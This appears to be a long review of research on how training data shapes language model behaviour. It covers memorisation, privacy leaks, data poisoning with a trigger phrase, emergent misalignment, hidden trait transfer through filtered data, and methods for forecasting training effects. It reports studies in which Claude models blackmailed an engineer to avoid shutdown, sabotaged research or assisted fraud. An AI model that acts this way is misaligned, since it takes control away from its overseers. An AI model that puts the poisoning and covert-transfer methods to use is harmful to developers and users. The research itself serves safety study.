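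Repetition reliably makes a text easier to extract word for word, and *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that larger models need fewer repetitions. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that repeating a text while the model still retains it adds little, as the error term would suggest, and recommends waiting until the memory has begun to decay. *When to Review* (2026) uses a scheduling rule from flashcard software to retrain the model on examples it is starting to predict badly. On questions about Wikipedia and code, this method recovered old knowledge that ordinary further training had lost, and the model learned new facts at least as well as it did with ordinary training.

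### Forgotten or hidden

A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still have that fact in its parameters. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training data for each fact repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. Training on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, raised this to 46%.

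The researchers tested the obvious explanation, that varied examples produce a more durable memory, by training models on one fact and then on ten others, varying the format of each separately. The table shows how often the models still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

| | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact as a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
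| First fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones. The format of the first fact made no clear difference. To know whether a fact will last, an auditor would therefore have to look at the data that comes after it.

In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the final model failed every question about a fact but still gave the statement of that fact a higher probability than before training. A median of 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained. This is evidence that training left a trace in the parameters, but it doesn't show that the model can use the fact.

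Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for some cases of this kind in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on biographies of new people whose details overlapped with those in B. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

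They reproduced this in a much simpler network, where each fact has an input vector made of a part common to all facts and a part of its own. If α is the strength of the common part, the similarity between any two facts is about α. Training on the new facts then moves the internal representation h of every old fact by about the same amount:

change in h ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

This is again similarity multiplied by error. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their errors point in the same direction, and every old fact shifts towards those answers. The facts in A become unreadable, but their positions relative to each other hardly change.

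The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales activations to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this helps with the new facts, whose distinguishing parts still favour wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, shrinking those parts hurts its predictions, so training reverses the shift and the old facts become readable again. Smaller changes that differ for each fact keep adding up and cause the final decline. Subtracting the common shift prevented the collapse in the transformer. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored the old facts.

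### Effects on other people's data

The same kind of interaction can expose personal information. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the Enron archive into encyclopedia text and fine-tuned models on it. Most experiments used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They then gave the models 25,000 prompts and counted how many of the addresses appeared in the output.

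In one experiment, researchers trained ten models, each on a larger share of the addresses than the last, from a tenth to all of them. The model trained on all the addresses revealed about 7.5 times as many from the original tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. These two models differ by nine tenths of the addresses, although Barez and colleagues describe the result as the effect of adding one individual's information. In 41 of the 45 pairs of models, the one trained on more addresses revealed more of the addresses both had trained on. These figures are for outputs sampled with some randomness.

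The model could also start outputting an address long after training on it. Up to a third of the memorisation in these experiments was of this type, which the researchers call assisted memorisation. They found 177 such addresses, removed later training text that contained the same names, and retrained. All but 10 stopped appearing. A privacy check right after training on someone's data can therefore miss a leak that appears only after the model trains on later data.

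Deleting training data also had side effects. Borkar and colleagues removed every address that a model revealed, retrained it without them, and repeated the same prompts. New addresses appeared, and it took four rounds before the prompts produced no more. Removing a random 10% also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance, they retrained five models without removing anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses. The original model had already ranked the newly exposed addresses among the more probable ones, so they were probably close to appearing before the deletion. Someone who asks a company to delete their data may make a stranger's address easier to extract, even if the company retrains the model without that data.

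### When a few documents are enough

In the image generators that Dai and Gifford studied, the influence of any single item shrank as the training set grew. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small group of malicious documents remained effective even in much larger training sets. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

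Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Ren and Sutherland's formula suggests another reason. If the phrase appears nowhere else, the model may treat the clean text as so different from text containing the phrase that training on it barely changes the phrase's effect.

The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned models instead of pretraining them. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect of a similar attack. The speed at which the effect faded depended on how the documents had been mixed into the training data, but the researchers could not say why because they had only three mixtures to compare.

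## Why can narrow training data change behaviour elsewhere?

The side effects described so far mostly involved single facts, names and phrases, but training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the interests of the people the model is meant to serve. The effect went away when the training requests gave a harmless purpose for the insecure code, so the flawed code cannot be the whole cause.

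### Wrong advice and right advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked every copy 44 questions that might bring out malicious or unethical behaviour. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

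Fine-tuning made a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, which suggests that the misalignment doesn't come from erasing safety training. It also doesn't seem to depend on hidden traces that the wrong answers might carry from the model that wrote them, which had instructions to be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. The model produced its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong ones. It still became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

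### Strengthening an existing character

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already represents. Pretraining text contains the words of many kinds of people, including villains, and a model has to represent them to predict what they say next. When a model is fine-tuned on flawed code, strengthening a malicious character makes that code more likely, which lowers the training loss. The same character also gives malicious answers to other questions.

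Wang and colleagues looked for such characters by model diffing, which means comparing a model before and after training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations.
2. They measured each feature's average strength on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 candidates that had grown.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
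4. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

The feature with the largest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. It is expected that these features cause misalignment, because step 3 selected them for that ability. Subtracting the toxic persona direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment, which is more informative.

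In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. Fine-tuning had also weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. When the researchers traced the harmful features across a million web documents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Only retraining without such stories would show whether a model needs them to develop these features.

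A small calculation shows how a character learned from code could affect a model's other answers. It uses what Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, call the persona selection model, which treats training as a choice between kinds of assistant. Suppose a model's answers come from a mixture of three characters. On an ordinary request, the helpful one writes insecure code 10% of the time and the other two 80% of the time. If the request gives a good reason for wanting insecure code, all three write it 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives each character's weight in the mixture after three training examples.

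| Character | Weight before training | After three ordinary requests | After three requests with a harmless purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98% | 9% | 98% |
| Malicious | 1.5% | 68% | 1.5% |
| Careless but kind | 0.5% | 23% | 0.5% |

The insecure code is equally strong evidence for malice and carelessness, so the ratio between them stays at 3 to 1, and malice ends up with more weight only because it started with more. When the code has a harmless purpose, it isn't evidence for either, so the weights don't change. Gradient training does not apply Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows why the same code could have such different effects in Betley's two versions of the training data.

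Real models do not seem to switch to a single character. In Wang and colleagues' tests, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering it with a satire feature caused factual errors. Different training sets strengthened different combinations of features, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour exactly matched that of a model steered with one feature.

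### Is the broad change just easier to learn?

A rival explanation, which does not involve characters, is that general harmfulness is simpler to learn. To write insecure code and stay harmless otherwise, a model has to learn both a behaviour and a condition for when to use it. Being harmful everywhere requires only the behaviour, so gradient descent might find that solution first. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which Turner and colleagues trained only a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. Such a change can do little more than detect one pattern in the activations and add one direction in response. Turner and colleagues also found models with as few as 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. The reinforcement learning result also supports this explanation, because one score per answer was enough to produce the broad change.

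The two accounts are compatible, since a ready-made character could be the reason the broad change is easy. For a behaviour that no familiar character has, the character account would predict little spread, but the simplicity account would still predict spread wherever learning the condition takes extra training.

Repairing a misaligned model gives some support to the idea that its bad behaviours share a cause. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Fine-tuning on secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. If the insecure code had taught the model many separate bad habits, health advice should not have worked so well. However, the copy repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so that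 habit had partly survived.

The toxic persona feature can also become more active before the model's behaviour visibly changes. When the researchers mixed wrong answers with correct ones in the training data, misalignment appeared once about 75% of the code or 25% of the health advice was wrong. The feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the answers were wrong.

### Inoculation prompting

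If the spread depends on how a model interprets its training examples, developers can try to change that interpretation. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" very rarely showed emergent misalignment when tested without that prompt.

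A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models the effect by assuming that a trait changes in proportion in the two situations:

change without the instruction ≈ k × change with the instruction

Suppose 80% of the training answers are short. A model that writes short answers 20% of the time has to change by 60 percentage points to match them. If an instruction to be brief already raises its rate to 75%, it only has to change by 5 points. If 80% of that change carries over to answers without the instruction (k = 0.8), those answers become short 4 points more often, compared with 60 points after ordinary training. The same principle applies in *New News*, where placing the news before the questions left the model little to learn.

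The researchers tried this on training answers that were playful and brief, when they wanted the model to learn only the playfulness. When they asked for brevity during training, the model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training, but picked up almost none of the brevity. The method can also overshoot. If the instruction makes 90% of the model's answers short, and fewer of the training answers are short, then matching the training data means becoming less brief, and the model may end up less brief than it started. The researchers saw a case of this in their tests, and other cases where the effect went in the wrong direction.

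An inoculated model still learns the trait. In the first paper, telling the inoculated models "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect. The models had learned to misbehave in contexts that resembled their training, so a test that used only ordinary prompts would have missed it. The code was the same with and without the instruction, but the instruction determined how far its effects spread. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the rival account, in which harmful data always produces a broad change.

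### Traits hidden in number sequences

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning partly to rule out hidden traces of the model that wrote the training data. Such traces do exist in other settings. Cloud and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect occurs reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in versions of Qwen and Gemma.

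The effect mostly depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting model, and a short derivation suggests why. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose parameters have moved by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of gradients of the model's outputs on a number prompt. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

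ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's parameters, whatever the prompt is about. The argument does not apply to a student with a different starting model, because its gradients are different. The argument also doesn't guarantee that every trait transfers. With Δ = (2, 1), J = (−1, 3) and η = 0.1, the student moves by (−0.1, 0.3), which is towards the teacher overall. But if a higher first parameter makes a model more likely to say it likes cats, the student becomes slightly less likely to say so.

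Unlike in this derivation, the student in the experiments is trained only on the numbers the teacher happened to write, and the teacher's trait can come from a prompt. Still, the effect depends on a shared starting point in practice too. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that it fell almost to zero when researchers trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o.

Most of the numbers written by a teacher model that favours cats would be the same if it favoured owls. Schrodi and colleagues therefore attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different traits would have written something different. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) describes a related experiment without a teacher. Long and Paulo took lists of random numbers and estimated how much training on each number would push a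 model towards a chosen favourite animal. They then excluded from the loss some of the numbers that pushed the other way, and the model's favourite changed, for instance from lions to elephants. These results are preliminary. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between copies of one model trained from different random starts. Their effect depends on the model's particular parameters, so a person could not find them by looking for numbers that mean "elephant".

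*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a low-cost kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so researchers cannot directly check whether this explanation applies to GPT-4.1.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues found a way to pass traits between models with different starting points. Their teacher models answered ordinary requests briefly while favouring a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer in which a keyword search or a language model found a reference to the target or positive sentiment towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, but training on them still transferred the preference, including from Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1.

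Further filtering did not help much. The next table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4.1 named the target when asked about its favourites, after training on Gemma's answers. After training on answers from a teacher with no preference for the target, the rates were near zero.

| Target | 10% of the data removed at random | Filtered by a model that knew how the data was made | Every answer paraphrased |
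|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter flagged at most 5.8% of the answers in any of these datasets. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, it flagged a list of things people forget for a party because the list included "bin liners", which an American would call "trash bags". Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn many such associations between wording and subject in pretraining. Different models would then share them, which could explain why the trait passes from one model family to another. The effect was stronger when the requests were open-ended, which gives the teacher more choice of words. It depended on the share of affected answers, whereas the effect of the poisoning attacks of Souly and colleagues depended on their number.

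This explanation is still a hypothesis, and one result fits it poorly. When the researchers produced the preference by steering the teacher's activations, the answers expressed it openly, but students trained on those answers usually picked it up less. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) supports the idea of a signal in the wording, reporting that simple numerical summaries of text, which depend on neither the teacher nor the student, can reveal the subject of the hidden preference. A trace too weak to find in one answer may be detectable across thousands. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *GhostBusters* introduces GradDiff, another way to identify the trait.

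Similar transfer happens in ordinary model development, where companies often train models on answers from earlier ones. Engels and Nanda studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. They traced the last two largely to the teacher, the model that wrote the training answers. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these traits, but dropping the prompts did not. Luo and colleagues similarly found that rewriting influential examples changed a model more than deleting them. Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the data carried the traits.

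A way of reasoning can transfer as well. In Koghuashvili's *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (2026), the teacher model had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for them. Student models trained on its reasoning and answers began to justify breaking a rule that required the safe option. This could happen even when they were trained only on dilemmas where both options were allowed, so a filter for rule-breaking would have removed nothing.

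### Training that spreads too little

Developers of safety training often have the opposite problem. In a test of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, a model works on its own in a fictional company and can do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training datasets meant to prevent this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each dataset, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

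| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning added | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

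Training on examples of the right action had a surprisingly weak effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, although the model only advises someone in those conversations. It also led to better results on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like cases lowered the test score without a matching improvement in the audit, which is risky because the test then no longer reveals a wider problem.

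The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no additional data.

Kutasov and colleagues also explain the original failure in terms of characters. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats, so in an unfamiliar scenario that reads like the start of a dramatic story, the model may fall back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, much of which comes from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The researchers therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the documents resembled the test. These models started from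 an earlier stage of training, so the rates are not comparable with those in the table. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, the models still gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", so they had not fully adopted the character. The researchers think it is important for the stories to show psychologically healthy AIs, for instance ones that set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, but they accept that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

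In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether earlier training documents affect how a model generalises from later training. They trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models could end up with different values. In the example of the three characters, this corresponds to changing the weights before training on the examples. Nobody can therefore work out how a model will generalise from a fine-tuning set by reading that set alone.

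Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But some training does carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, each of these problems already had public tests to train against. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new problems a year after the blackmail results and found frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

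## Can the effects of training data be predicted beforehand or detected afterwards?

Researchers discovered most of the side effects of narrow training by testing for them afterwards. A developer would rather know what a model will learn from a dataset before paying for the training run, or at least be able to find out afterwards without guessing what to test for. Current forecasts work well for changes that appear throughout a dataset and poorly for rare ones. Most evidence that methods for detecting changes after training work comes from models that researchers trained in unusually narrow ways.

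### Persona vectors

One way to screen a dataset is to measure how strongly it expresses a trait that worries the developer, such as flattery. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, represent the trait as a direction in the model's activations:

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, one that shows the trait and one that is neutral.
2. Run the model on all the answers and average the activations at one layer, separately for each kind.
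3. Subtract the neutral average from the other average. The result is the persona vector, v.
4. Run the model on the answers in the proposed training set and compute how far each activation a extends in the direction of v. This is the projection of a onto v, (a · v)/‖v‖.
5. Do the same for the answers the model itself would give to the training prompts, and subtract their average projection from that of the training answers.

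Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the average activation is (4, 3) for the training answers and (2, 1) for the model's own answers, the projections are 24/5 = 4.8 and 10/5 = 2. The difference of 2.8 means the training answers are more flattering than the model's, so training on them should make the model more flattering. If the model's own answers already had a projection of 4.6, the difference would be only 0.2, and training would make the model only slightly more flattering.

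The simple method that Kowal and colleagues tested also gives high scores to text the model would have written anyway, and Step 5 addresses this weakness. The main limitation of persona vectors is that someone has to name the trait first, so a screen for flattery will not reveal that a dataset teaches a model to invent web links.

### Preferred and rejected answers

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the company Goodfire that produces its own list of worrying traits. It works on preference data, the pairs of preferred and rejected answers used in DPO.

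The method starts from a standard result about training with a reward r and a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best possible model under these conditions is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is a sum of separate scores, for example one for correctness and one for bold type, each score multiplies the probability of an answer by its own factor. In the next table, half of a model's answers are correct and a fifth use bold type. The preference data favour both, each by a factor of 3.

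| Answer | Before training | After training | After training with bold type taken out of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with bold | 10% | 32% | 15% |
| Correct, plain | 40% | 43% | 60% |
| Wrong, with bold | 10% | 11% | 5% |
| Wrong, plain | 40% | 14% | 20% |

Training raises the share of answers that are correct from 50% to 75%, but it also raises the share that use bold type from 20% to 43%, which the developer may not have wanted. Forecasting this requires a list of concepts and a measure of how much more often each appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

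Bhalla and colleagues take the concepts from a sparse autoencoder. Single features can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they work with clusters of features that tend to be active together:

1. Group the training examples by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer is the preferred one.
2. Within each group, measure how much more often each concept's features are active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.
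3. Subtract the same measure for the rest of the dataset.
4. Keep a result only if it points in the same direction in two separate halves of the data.

Step 1 ignores the preferences because using them would build the result into the groups. Step 3 corrects for differences found throughout the dataset. For example, preferred answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

A second version of the method groups the examples by their prompts instead, which can separate cases that an overall count would mix together. For example, if the preferred answers contain more refusals, that is desirable when the prompts ask for something dangerous but not when they ask for ordinary advice.

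To test both versions, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the first part of Dolci, an open dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models. They forecast from Dolci's preference data how DPO would change the model's answers, then ran DPO and compared the answers before and after. Forecasts from the version that starts from concepts in the answers explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9), compared with 58% for the version that starts from prompts.

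An R² of 0.9 is impressive, especially since DPO can make even preferred answers less likely, as Ren and Sutherland showed. But the prompts for this comparison came from Dolci, so the R² measures how well the method predicts behaviour on prompts like those in the training data. Emergent misalignment was surprising because it appeared on questions unlike any in the training set. The forecast and the measurement also used the same list of features, so both would miss a change that no feature represents.

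Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to rare prompts. Many of the prompt clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

### What Dolci was teaching

The method revealed several things in Dolci that its makers presumably did not intend to teach:

- Some preferred answers complied with harmful requests that the rejected answers refused.
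- Answers to speculative physics questions flattered the user and adopted the user's framing without correcting it.
- Some examples taught the model to write fan fiction on questionable themes.
- Others contained details of well-known benchmarks. A model that recognises a test question is harder to evaluate.
- Answers on sensitive subjects, such as returning to work after a difficult period, contained many hyperlinks.

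All five tendencies grew after DPO. Almost all of the links that the model produced were invented. On standard safety tests, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after DPO than before. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

Ai2, the research institute that publishes Dolci and Olmo, describes one fan-fiction cluster in which the prompts asked for stories about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish nearby. Preference training made Olmo more willing to write these stories. Evaluators would be unlikely to think of testing for this. Ai2 also points out that the investigation depended on open data. The researchers could read the individual pairs of answers and rerun parts of the training, which outsiders cannot do with most commercial models.

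### Removing a concept from the training signal

If a forecast reveals an unwanted concept, the developer can try to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways of doing this:

- Filtering deletes the examples, or the individual tokens, that carry the concept.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the training prompts.
- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so that the model has less need to learn it.
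- Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score s from the reward, giving r − λs, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The last column of the table above is an example.

The researchers first planted traits in the training data, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. Models learned a trait even when only 5% of the prompts had answers that showed it, and one model mentioned goblins in half its answers to standard test questions. The remedies mostly worked on these planted traits, but deleting tokens was less reliable for traits like cheerfulness, which affect a whole answer.

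Formatting allowed a more exact test because a program can count bold type, tables, emoji, dashes and horizontal lines. Reward shaping and deleting tokens best restored formatting to its level before DPO, generally with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. However, a correction aimed at one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. The calculation in the table assumes concepts are independent, which is not true of kinds of formatting. Corrections based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but weaker, perhaps because the autoencoder has separate features for bold type in different settings, such as web text and mathematical documents.

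Reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can at most prevent the model from learning to comply, whereas a larger λ in reward shaping pushes it further towards refusing than the data would. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering the preferred answers also failed, and the refusal direction lost some of its effect on the trained model, perhaps because parameter changes that cancelled the steering also lowered the loss. Steering the rejected answers worked better.

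The remedies did much less for behaviours tied to particular prompts. Even the best remedy had a statistically significant effect only on invented links, and not on physics flattery, fan fiction or benchmark knowledge. Removing the questionable fan fiction from the preference data didn't stop DPO from strengthening the behaviour. The researchers found a much larger cluster of such stories in the data from an earlier training stage, and suspect that other preference examples amplified what the model had learned there. Rosser and Lee suspected something similar when ordinary assistant habits persisted despite the removal of fine-tuning examples.

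Flattery in general was also hard to change, because the model was already highly flattering before DPO and DPO had hardly affected it. Stronger reward shaping only returned flattery to its earlier level before damaging other abilities. However, the researchers could make the model much more playful by rewarding activations that extended further along a persona vector for playfulness. A developer can therefore know about an unwanted behaviour in advance and still have no good way to prevent it, particularly if few examples teach it or the model has already learned it.

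### When clean data makes poison work

Screening a dataset in isolation can also miss its effect, which can depend on what else the model trains on. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples of cheating at coding tasks, each with an inoculation prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the models gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to the rate before training. When these examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 16%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt did not change.

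They explain this with a regression model, and a small calculation shows how the explanation works. Let the strength of a trait be

trait = 3a × task + b × trigger

where task is 1 for coding problems and 0 otherwise, and trigger is 1 if the inoculation prompt is present. Training sets a and b. In the poisoned data, task and trigger are always both 1 and the trait is 1, so any a and b with 3a + b = 1 will fit. Training usually favours small weights, and the smallest pair that fits, measured by a² + b², is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The model has mostly linked the trait to coding, and the trigger on a different kind of request produces a trait of only 0.1.

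If the training data also includes clean coding problems without the trigger, where the trait is 0, then 3a = 0, so b has to be 1. The trigger alone now produces the full trait. The poisoned examples are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot predict the result by auditing only those examples.

### Forecasting which neurons will matter

Some researchers try to forecast how training will change a model's internals. This is useful for fine-tuning methods that save computation by training only the neurons that matter for a task. If the task is new to the model, the neurons that matter before training may not be the ones that matter afterwards. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) estimate how much each neuron will matter afterwards, without running the full training.

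They measure a neuron's current importance, E, by how much the output would change if the neuron's activation came from a different, altered input. A gradient gives a quick approximation of this. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model once on a random 1% of the training data, with a step size 1% of the usual one. The resulting change in the parameters, Δθ, shows the direction in which training is heading.
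2. Assume that full training would go K times as far in the same direction.
3. Compute S, the gradient of E with respect to the parameters, at the starting point and at the assumed end point.
4. Estimate the later importance from the average of the two gradients:

E(after) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Suppose there is one parameter, θ = 1, and the neuron's importance is θ². If Δθ is 0.1 and K is 10, training ends at θ = 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The gradient of θ² is 2θ, which is 2 at the start and 4 at the end, so the estimate is 1 + ½(2 + 4) × 1 = 4. The true value is also 2² = 4. Someone who looked only at the starting model would estimate the neuron's importance as 1.

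The right K is unknown, so the method averages the results for ten values. In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning the neurons chosen this way gave better results than fine-tuning neurons chosen by existing methods. Using 10% of the data for the trial run worked worse than using 1%. The method's advantage over just measuring importance in the trial model grew as the tasks became harder.

The method still needs a short training run, so developers can't use it to forecast from the starting parameters and data alone. It also assumes that training continues in roughly the direction it began. An abrupt reorganisation, such as the formation of induction heads, would probably break that assumption. A developer who knows which neurons will matter for a task still doesn't know what the trained model will write.

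### Forecasts and hindsight

A forecast of how training data will affect a model has to be recorded before anyone sees the result, because it is easy to find an early sign of the result afterwards and conclude that it was predictable. A fair test of forecasts also has to count the ones that were wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" feature by studying models that were already misaligned. Now that researchers know about the feature, they can watch for it in later training runs, where it may give early warning of misalignment. Developers can also use persona vectors to make forecasts before training starts, by extracting the vector and scoring the dataset.

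The findings about Dolci include both kinds. Ai2 describes the increase in harmful compliance as a known problem, which Goodfire then traced to particular examples. The increase in stories about dying fish was closer to a forecast, because no one had thought to look for it. But Bhalla and colleagues chose to report the most striking behaviours, so these successes do not show how often a striking prediction is wrong. The R² figures are better evidence of forecasting ability, because they compare predicted and measured changes across many clusters, including those where the prediction was poor.

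Some of the data needed to predict the effects of reinforcement learning doesn't exist beforehand, because the model writes its own answers during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during this kind of training. The hope is that identifying the pressure behind a misaligned trait will let developers change the trait at its source.

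### Comparing a model before and after training

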